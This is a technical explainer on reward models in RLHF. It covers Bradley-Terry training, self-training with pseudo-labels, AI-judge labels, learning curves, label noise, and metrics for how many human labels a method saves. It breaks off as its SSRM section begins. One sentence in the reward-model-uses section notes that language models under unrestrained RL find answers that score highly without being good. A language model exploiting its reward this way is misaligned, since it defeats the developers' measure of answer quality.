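# Measuring how many human labels self-training and AI labels save in reward modeling

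## Training a reward model from human comparisons and from substitutes

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to an answer, with higher numbers for answers that people would like better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a language model trained to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. During RLHF, the language model produces a great many trial answers, and the reward model scores them in place of a human rater. The reward model is itself trained on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have tried to use fewer of them. Some use the reward model to label part of its own training data, and others use a second language model to do the labeling. How many human judgments either method saves depends heavily on what it is compared with.

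### Comparisons

The basic unit of human data is the comparison, in which a person sees one prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second.

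Comparisons became the standard format because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a comparison label means only that the chosen answer is better than the alternative, and both answers may be wrong or both right.

How a project collects comparisons affects how one counts labels. Some projects ask for a graded judgment on a five-point or eight-point scale, then usually reduce it to a simple choice before training. Others ask for a ranking. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap considerably, and when the researchers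 shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are therefore worth less than 36 separate judgments, but a dataset's size in pairs does not show the difference.

### From comparisons to scores

The step from choices to scores rests on an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

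P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

To build the function r, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives the resulting loss for one comparison:

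loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that A wins. If the human chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the human chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The slope of the loss sets the size of the correction. It equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer winning, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A label the model already predicted with confidence therefore changes the model very little.

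Liu and colleagues note that when only the last layer is trainable, training the reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' internal representations. Human comparisons are then needed only to set the weights on features that pretraining has already produced, not to teach the network language or facts. This helps to explain why a modest number of labels can be effective.

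### Accuracy on held-out pairs

To test a reward model, researchers set aside comparisons that are not used in training. The model scores both answers in each pair, and a pair counts as correct if the answer that the human chose gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, so 710 out of 1,000 is 71%. Guessing yields 50%. Some tests use more answers per prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones. Guessing yields 25% on those prompts, so accuracies from different tests are not comparable.

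A reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy when people disagree about which answer is better, because it cannot agree with all of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. If each labeler's choice is an independent draw from a shared pool of opinion, agreement of 72.6% caps even a perfect predictor at about 84%. That leaves a fairly narrow range above the 50% floor in which training methods can differ, and chance in the choice of test pairs can obscure the differences. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Benchmarks with verified right answers do not have this ceiling, but they measure correctness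 more than preference.

### What the reward model is for

The simplest use leaves the language model untouched. In best-of-N sampling, it writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Rejection sampling goes a step further and trains the language model on those winning answers. In full reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, receives its score, and shifts toward whatever scores well. Because the reward model is imperfect, unrestrained training tends to find answers that score highly without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting point:

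objective = average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and τ sets how heavily it counts.

Researchers often judge the final language model by its win rate, which is how often a human or machine judge prefers its answers to another model's. A rate of 50% means a tie. Win rate can differ from what reward-model accuracy would suggest. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on the downstream tasks. The relationship was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Once the reward model was moderately good, further accuracy improved performance little, and some high-scoring reward models helped little because they came from a different model family than the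 language model being trained. A method could therefore save many labels as measured by accuracy but hardly any as measured by win rate.

### Self-training

Unlabeled pairs are cheap, since a language model can write two answers to any prompt. The verdict is the expensive part. In self-training, the reward model supplies it. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, describe the loop in its generic form:

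1. Train a reward model on a small set of human comparisons.
2. Run it over a large pool of unlabeled pairs. The answer it favors in each pair becomes the pseudo-label, and the probability it gives to that answer is its confidence.
3. Keep the pairs whose confidence reaches a threshold, 0.8 in their experiments, and drop the rest.
4. Retrain on the human comparisons together with the kept pairs, then return to step 2 with the new model.

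Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability threshold of 0.8 requires a score difference of at least 1.39, so the pair in the numerical example, with a difference of 0.8, would be excluded. Because each round relabels the whole pool, that pair could still enter later, and an early wrong label could still be corrected.

Without the filter in step 3, the loop has almost nothing to learn from. If the model trained on its own probabilities, its predictions would equal its targets and every correction would be zero. Converting each probability into a hard label does produce corrections, but they only widen score differences in the direction they already have. He et al. cite the standard result that training on all the pseudo-labels does not change performance.

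The filter also keeps out errors. If the model's confidence is accurate, pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.8 are wrong at most one time in five, while those near 0.5 are wrong about half the time. The next round treats any remaining errors as correct labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) treats this spread of errors from round to round as a main difficulty of self-training and also discards low-confidence pseudo-labels. *West-of-N* (2024) instead keeps the pairs above a chosen confidence quantile, and *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the current prediction with an average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds.

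The self-training filter mostly keeps pairs with a clear winner, and labels on such pairs carry little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a human label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. That product is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 and below 0.05 at 0.95. Liu and colleagues discuss using this quantity to choose pairs for annotators, which favors uncertain pairs. Since even human labels would have added little for most of the pairs the filter keeps, 300,000 pseudo-labels can't be counted as 300,000 human comparisons saved. Any gain from them probably comes from the wider range of prompts and answers, where training on easy cases can also improve the scores of similar but harder ones.

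People still have to provide the first set of comparisons. He et al. warn that with very few labels, the initial model may be too weak to label anything reliably. *West-of-N* sets the threshold by performance on validation data. If that data consists of human comparisons, the count of labels used should include them.

### AI labels

The other substitute is an AI label, a preference label from a separate language model acting as a judge. AI labels add knowledge from outside the reward model, while self-training can only extend what the reward model has already learned.

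*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical way to label comparisons with a language model as the judge. The judge receives written instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the prompt with two answers numbered 1 and 2. The researchers record the probability that the judge's next word is "1" or "2". Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers present each pair in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The researchers then train the reward model to match these proportions rather than a single preferred answer.

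Training on AI labels requires no human comparisons in principle. In practice, people write the judge's instructions, pick the examples and check its labels against human opinion, usually by measuring the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which the judge and a human annotator favor the same answer. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs per task and used the best-performing instructions for each. So even a reward model trained only on AI labels can depend indirectly on several thousand human ones. Other projects explicitly combine human and AI labels. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first work on AI feedback took its harmlessness labels from a language model and its helpfulness labels from people.

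AI labels are attractive because they are much cheaper than human ones. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than one cent. He also cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, because each new label from the same judge reflects the same leanings, such as a preference for its own text. How many human labels an AI label is worth may therefore depend on how many of each kind the reward model already has. In the textbook's chapter on synthetic data, Lambert writes that AI judging became dependable with GPT-4-class models, and that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

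### How many labels, compared with what?

Researchers who claim success with either substitute often train a reward model on a small share of a dataset's human labels plus pseudo-labels or AI labels. They then report that it matches or nearly matches the full-label reference, a model trained on every human label. In an invented example, a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and a new method uses the human labels for 5,000 of them. It reaches 72% accuracy, against 73% for the full-label reference. The headline factor, dataset size divided by human labels used, is 20.

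That figure doesn't account for how accurate a reward model trained on the 5,000 labels alone would be. This supervised baseline might already reach 70%, and ordinary training might need only 15,000 labels to match the new method's 72%. The method would then have matched the accuracy from 15,000 human labels (its equivalent human labels) using 5,000, a saving factor of 3. If ordinary training needed 80,000 labels to reach 72%, the saving factor would be 16. The headline factor is 20 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a learning curve, which plots the accuracy of ordinary training at a range of label counts. A paper that reports only the new method and the full-label reference does not include one.

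## The learning curve: accuracy against the number of human labels

Every estimate of saved labels depends on a learning curve, whether or not the researchers draw one, so errors in the curve carry over into the estimate.

### Building a curve

Researchers shuffle the human comparisons and take subsets of increasing size. Each subset usually contains the previous one, so the step from 2,000 to 4,000 labels keeps the old comparisons and adds new ones. The researchers train a separate reward model on each subset, always starting from the same pretrained network, and test every model on the same held-out pairs. Separate runs take more compute than saving copies of one model partway through a single long run, but they let every model finish training. Most training runs shrink the updates toward zero by the end, and a copy saved midway would miss that final phase. The researchers plot the number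 of labels on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width.

One run at each size is rarely enough, because the result depends on which comparisons fall into the subset and on random choices during training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) repeated every point on its curves with 30 random seeds, each with its own test set of 2,000 comparisons. With ordinary training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.2 points between seeds. At a typical value of 1.7, averaging 30 runs gives a standard error of 0.3 points. Averaging three runs gives a standard error of about one point, which is as much as many reward models gain from doubling the data.

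The curve also depends on how researchers enlarge the subsets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added whole prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their subsets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues added whole annotators, so their small subsets reflect the opinions of fewer people. Picking individual comparisons at random would make the small subsets more varied and probably raise accuracy at the start of the curve.

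The curve also depends on what counts as one label. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), each training pair set the best of N sampled answers against a random one or the worst one. With a frozen Llama-3.1-8B network and a linear scoring layer, 2,048 pairs built from 16 answers each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built from two. On an axis that counts pairs, this is a fourfold reduction. However, a reward model picked the best answers. A person finding the best of 16 by pairwise comparison would need at least 15 judgments for each training pair, or about 31,000 in total.

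Kaufmann and colleagues' own method has the same problem. It matched the final RewardBench 2 score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it relied on an extra signal, which was how strongly four annotators agreed on each pair. It therefore needed 2.8 times as many individual human judgments as ordinary training.

### The usual shape

Researchers often describe a learning curve with a power law plus a constant:

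error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and the error is one minus the accuracy. The constant c is the error that remains however many labels the model receives. The rest is reducible error, and its size depends on a. Each doubling of n multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−b), so b determines how quickly it falls.

With c = 0.25, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, each doubling of the number of labels removes 19% of the reducible error. Accuracy is then 64.9% at 1,000 labels, 66.8% at 2,000, 68.4% at 4,000, 69.6% at 8,000, 71.4% at 32,000 and 72.1% at 64,000. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels adds 1.9 points, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 adds 0.7. On average, each label added in the first doubling raises accuracy about 90 times as much as each label added in the last.

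A simpler rule assumes that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of labels doubles, which makes the curve a straight line on the logarithmic axis. Over three or four doublings, the line and the power law are hard to tell apart. The line would eventually pass 100% accuracy, though.

### Published curves for reward models

The early reference curves come from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, then trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. The eightfold increase in labels therefore added a little over three points.

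*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, gives a rough fit for reward models trained on its helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P / 10^11) + 0.015·log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, close to the figure for summaries. But when the same researchers trained on Stiennon and colleagues' data, they found irregular curves, with a sharp change in behavior between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They concluded that simple predictions were difficult on that data.

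The accuracy gained by doubling the number of labels varies widely between datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) plotted learning curves for four public preference datasets, using networks of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the highest average gain, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the network. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much accuracy the full set adds over a subset of 10% to 25%. Almost any label-saving method will look good on a dataset where extra labels add little accuracy.

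Kaufmann and colleagues measured a nearly flat learning curve. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons with four annotations per pair, and used one annotation per pair for training. After they removed long texts, ties and the test set, about 5,800 comparisons remained. After three passes through the data, accuracy on MultiPref test pairs was 71.0% with a tenth of the comparisons and 70.9% with all of them.

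Results from much larger datasets are mixed. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million pairs built from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. As the data grew, test loss on adversarial tests fell as a power law at every model size. On tests with objectively right answers, the smallest model did not improve, while the larger ones improved on more of the benchmarks. On some other tests, loss did not fall with more data at any model size. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers trained separate reward models on nearly every popular open preference dataset and another on all of them combined. None of these models beat the one trained on their own curated mixture, and they concluded that adding more pairs is not enough. Curation changed the quality of the labels as well as their number, so this comparison between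 datasets is not a learning curve.

Aouad and colleagues plotted reward instead of accuracy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers to label the comparisons, and they treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to choose the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. At the best value of N, the true reward of the chosen answer grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

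They derive the same form from a simple argument. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, so a language model that learns from them can at best pick the best of those answers that fit the prompt. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of many draws exceeds the average by about σ times the square root of 2·log(number of draws). This gives an upper bound on the gain:

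gain ≤ σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of answers relevant to any one prompt. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M rises by only 40%. The experiment contains no human labels, so it supports the shape of the curve more than any particular number of labels.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

The ceiling of about 84% for the InstructGPT labelers assumes that the same share m of labelers prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two randomly chosen labelers then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², so an agreement rate of 73% implies m ≈ 0.84. A perfect predictor always picks the more popular answer, so it matches a random labeler with probability m.

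That is the most favorable case. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but the perfect predictor would be only 73% accurate. An agreement rate therefore gives a range for the ceiling, and its true value depends on whether the disagreement is spread out or concentrated in pairs where people are evenly split. The table applies this calculation to agreement rates from Stiennon and colleagues and from Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026).

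| Data | Whose judgments | Agreement | Implied ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labelers and researchers | 77% | 77–87% |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers among themselves | 73% | 73–84% |
| News summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labelers among themselves | 66.9% | 67–79% |
| HH-RLHF dialogues (Wu) | Researchers and annotators | 63% | 63–75% |
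| HH-RLHF dialogues (Wu) | 50 online participants and the dataset's labels | 56.1% | 56–67% |

The calculation assumes that everyone's choices come from the same distribution of opinions, which is probably false for the last row. In Anthropic's fit, a large model reaches 72% accuracy on the helpfulness data, above the implied ceiling of 67%, so the online participants evidently judged differently from the original annotators.

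On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the labelers agreed with one another. A model can exceed this rate by learning the majority view, which individual labelers do not always share, so the rate is not a strict ceiling, though people sometimes treat it as one. The highest achievable accuracy also rises if each test label combines several opinions, as in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests against the majority of four annotations. When a reward model supplies perfectly consistent labels, as in Aouad and colleagues' noise-free experiments, disagreement imposes no ceiling, and the curve can keep rising where one based on human labels would flatten.

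Near the ceiling, a curve looks flat even while the model is still learning. In the worked example, doubling the labels from 32,000 to 64,000 raises accuracy by 0.7 points. To detect that gain at two standard errors, researchers would need about 33,000 test pairs if they tested the two models on separate sets. They would need fewer if they tested both models on the same pairs, because only pairs on which the models differ add noise. If the models differ on a tenth of the pairs, about 8,000 pairs are enough, which is still more than many preference test sets contain.

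A learning curve can be flat because of overfitting, even when more labels could still improve accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data instead of three, accuracy on the same kind of test pairs rose from 71.8% with a tenth of the labels to 74.2% with all of them. Overfitting therefore at least partly explains the flat curve at 71%. A label-saving method that reached 73% would beat the full-label reference trained for three passes but fall short of the one trained for two.

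### How uncertain the fitted curves are

A power law with a constant has three parameters, and a typical curve has only five to ten points to fit them to. A change in one parameter can also be offset by changes in the others. The worked example used c = 0.25, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. A curve with c = 0.20, a = 0.49 and b = 0.17 stays within about a third of a point of it between 1,000 and 16,000 labels, and no realistic experiment in that range could tell the two apart. Yet their accuracy ceilings are 75% and 80% respectively, and at a million labels they differ by 1.6 points. Any estimate that relies on extrapolating a fitted curve is subject to this uncertainty.

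The choice of formula is uncertain too. For the smallest model in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Growth in proportion to M or to the square root of M fit far worse. With noisy labels, plain log M fit slightly better for this model. For the two larger models trained on clean labels, the square root of log M fit better by a statistically significant margin. The two formulas are similar because the gain per doubling of M is constant under plain log M and shrinks by only about a quarter across the range under the square root of log M.

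The most thorough recent measurement of uncertainty in learning-curve fits used activation probes rather than reward models. Activation probes are small classifiers that read the internal activations of a frozen language model, for instance to detect whether a conversation is high-stakes. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic examples, with eight random draws for most training-set sizes, and fitted a four-parameter formula to 492 learning curves. One parameter was the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement.

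Of the 492 curves, 68 were flat and had no meaningful half-gain size. For 143 of the other 424, the 95% interval for the half-gain size was wider than a factor of ten, so the data might be compatible with both 50 and 500 examples. Intervals this wide were more common among curves that were still climbing at the largest size, about half of which had them. A higher final level with slower learning fits those curves about as well as a lower final level with faster learning.

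Probes are much smaller than reward models and are trained on a different kind of data, so the one-in-three proportion does not apply directly to reward models. But reward-model curves usually have fewer runs per size and rise more gently, and neither makes a fit more certain. A paper that gives a label count from a fitted curve without an interval probably overstates the count's precision.

### Test pairs, RewardBench and RewardBench 2

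So far the vertical axis has mostly been accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset. These pairs have the same kinds of prompts and answers as the training data, and the same pool of annotators labeled them. Benchmarks test whether the reward model is also accurate on other kinds of data. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, covers chat, reasoning and safety with 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. In many pairs one answer is clearly better, as when working code is paired with buggy code.

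RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from real conversations that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The total score weights all six domains equally, although one has 495 prompts and another has 102, so a gain in a small domain can move the total a lot. The domain on precise instructions has 160 prompts, so an accuracy of 40% there has a standard error of nearly four points.

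Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same models on all three measures:

| Share of training labels | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of comparisons | 580 | 1,160 | 2,300 | 4,600 | 5,800 |
| MultiPref test pairs, three passes | 71.0 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| MultiPref test pairs, two passes | 71.8 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench, three passes | 65.2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
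| RewardBench 2, three passes | 33.2 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |

On MultiPref test pairs with three passes, 580 labels did as well as 5,800. A researcher who looked only at that result could report a tenfold saving in labels without using any label-saving method. On RewardBench 2, increasing the number of labels from 580 to 5,800 raised the score by 19 points, from not far above the 25% expected from guessing to more than 50%.

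The third pass through the data lowered accuracy on MultiPref but raised it on RewardBench 2, mostly in the domain that tests whether an answer stays on topic. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that longer training made the model overfit to the details of MultiPref but also improved its ability to detect off-topic answers, which transfers.

Shen and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. More data usually improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but for most datasets and tasks it did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. On safety, training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The two papers' results may come from different parts of the same curve, because Kaufmann and colleagues' largest training set was smaller than the roughly 10,000 comparisons that Shen and colleagues found sufficient. The base networks and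 datasets also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. A saving on one of these measures is weak evidence of a saving on the others.

### Accuracy and the trained language model

Malik and colleagues found a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of reinforcement learning. Their language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Training with reward models that matched it in model family and training prompts raised that average to about 60, whether the reward models scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2.

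*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports a negative correlation, among top models, between the original RewardBench score and the quality of the language model after RLHF. This can happen if the top models were tuned to the benchmark, and it doesn't imply that accuracy is useless across the full range of models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. Malik and colleagues draw on that paper to explain part of this, noting that training also depends on how much the reward model's scores vary between answers to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a model that scores good answers slightly above bad ones can be as accurate as one that scores them far above.

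### When accuracy and reward margin come apart

Wu tested this gap by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 human-labeled training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three seeds) on each version. Besides accuracy on 8,552 clean test pairs, Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones.

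For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The margin shrank much sooner, halving at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma, according to fitted curves.

The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A wins in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the training data. The reward model should still rank A first, so accuracy does not suffer, but the score difference drops to 0.66. Random errors pull every probability toward 50% but not past it. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities bunched up around 50%.

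In practice, noisy labels lower accuracy somewhat, because a model trained on a finite number of them ranks some pairs in the wrong order. Shen and colleagues describe reward models as robust until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. At 30%, their models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing, which is right half the time.

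It is less clear how much a smaller margin matters. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so halving all of them would not change which answer is chosen. In reinforcement learning, a developer could offset this by also halving τ, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller margin is therefore a warning sign, but it matters only if the ranking of answers also gets worse.

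Wu checked the ranking with a best-of-N test on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers each, using the reward model trained on clean labels as the judge. The gain from choosing the best answer shrank as corruption grew and vanished at 50%, although each corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N. The result at 50% is expected because accuracy had also fallen to chance, but the 10% to 30% range is more worrying because the gain was already shrinking while accuracy barely changed. Since the judge learned from the same dataset as the models under test, the experiment shows a loss of agreement with that judge, and human raters might have found a larger or smaller loss.

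Random errors also do the least damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both networks lost nearly all their signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Errors in AI labels and pseudo-labels are unlikely to be random. If a judge consistently gets close calls wrong, its labels could do much more damage than an equal number of careless human mistakes.

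## Converting a gain in accuracy into a number of human labels

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of human labels. The vertical distance between the curves for a new method and ordinary supervised training is the accuracy gained from the same number of labels. The horizontal distance is the number of labels saved at the same accuracy. Scores at a single label count give only the vertical distance, so they don't show how many labels the method saves.

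### Definitions

Let S(n) be the accuracy that ordinary supervised training reaches with n human labels, M(n) the accuracy of the new method with the same n labels, and N the number of labels in the full dataset. The vertical reading is:

accuracy gained = M(n) − S(n)

For the horizontal reading, one looks for the label count E at which ordinary training catches up with the method:

S(E) = M(n)

E is the number of equivalent human labels, and two measures of the saving follow from it:

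labels saved = E − n

saving factor = E / n

Two other figures need less information:

headline factor = N / n

gap recovered = (M(n) − S(n)) / (S(N) − S(n))

The gap recovered depends on accuracy, unlike the headline factor, but it uses the supervised curve only at its two ends. In the earlier invented example, the method closed two of the three points between baseline and reference, so the gap recovered is two-thirds whether the equivalent is 15,000 labels or 80,000. If the supervised curve rises throughout and the method scores between its two ends, the saving factor is between 1 and the headline factor.

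That range can be very wide. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that scored 75.6% on summaries after training on 3,000 summarization labels, against 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. In a related test, an ordinary reward model with 5,000 labels scored 56.5%, so the 3,000 labels were worth more than 5,000 and fewer than 92,000. The saving factor is therefore between 1.7 and the headline figure of 31. The count of 3,000 also excludes the labels in a general preference dataset that the first model had trained on beforehand.

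The formula for the gap recovered comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023), who called it performance gap recovered. Their scale runs from the weak model's accuracy to the accuracy of the strong model trained on true labels. For label savings, the scale starts at the supervised baseline instead, and both ends use the same network.

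Equivalent human labels also have a precedent in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much Python training data a language model saves by first pretraining on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on D_F characters of code, then found how many additional characters, D_T, a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss if trained from scratch. Their "effective data multiplier", (D_F + D_T) / D_F, is the saving factor with characters in place of labels. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of code, D_T was about 1,000 times D_F.

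### Averaging the saving over a range of accuracies

A saving factor describes one operating point. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) instead averaged the horizontal distance over a range of accuracies. The paper compared two ways to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, for text classification. The usual way is to add a new output layer, called a head. The other is to place each example in a fill-in-the-blank sentence, called a prompt, and train the model to predict the missing word, such as "yes" or "no".

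Their measure, the average data advantage, takes five steps:

1. Train both versions on 10 examples, then on larger and larger subsets up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.
2. At each size, record the best accuracy reached with that many examples or fewer. This keeps the curves from ever falling.
3. Find the band of accuracies that both curves cover.
4. Compute the area between the two curves inside this band, joining the measured points with straight lines. Where the head needs fewer examples than the prompt, the area counts as negative.
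5. Divide the area by the height of the band.

As a formula, with a_low and a_high as the edges of the band:

average data advantage = (1 / (a_high − a_low)) × ∫ [examples the head needs to reach a − examples the prompt needs to reach a] da

The area is measured in examples times accuracy points, so dividing it by accuracy points gives a number of examples. Suppose the head needs 1,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy, 3,000 to reach 75% and 9,000 to reach 80%, while the prompt needs 400, 1,000 and 4,000. The prompt then saves 600, 2,000 and 5,000 examples at the three levels. The saving averages 1,300 examples over the lower half of the band and 3,500 over the upper half, so the area is 5 × 1,300 + 5 × 3,500 = 24,000. Dividing by the band's height of 10 points gives an average advantage of 2,400 examples.

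On MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 examples that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt's average advantage was 3,506 examples, with an uncertainty of 536. Le Scao and Rush estimated the uncertainty with what they call a bootstrap. They left out one of the four head runs and one of the four prompt runs, recomputed the advantage for each of the 16 combinations, and took the standard deviation. This standard deviation is probably too small, because the combinations share most of their runs. If the curves were plain averages of four runs, it would be about 60% of the true standard error.

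The same measure can be used to separate the causes of a saving. Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names so that the model could not use their meaning. On MNLI, this version still had an advantage of 3,355 examples over the head, and restoring the real words added only 150 ± 252, so nearly all of the benefit came from the fill-in-the-blank format.

An average saving measured in examples gives most weight to the top of the band, where both methods need the most data. In the invented example, the upper half of the band supplies 73% of the area, although the saving factor is lowest at 80%. The average also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curve, the advantage rose on MNLI but fell on some other tasks. Stretching the axis would not change the equivalent at a single operating point on a fully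 measured curve, because both curves would stretch together. But a single-point equivalent depends on one score, so noise in that score is not averaged out.

### SSRM: the setup

The area method needs points on both curves at many sizes. The published scores for Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), the self-training method of He and colleagues, allow only single-point conversions.

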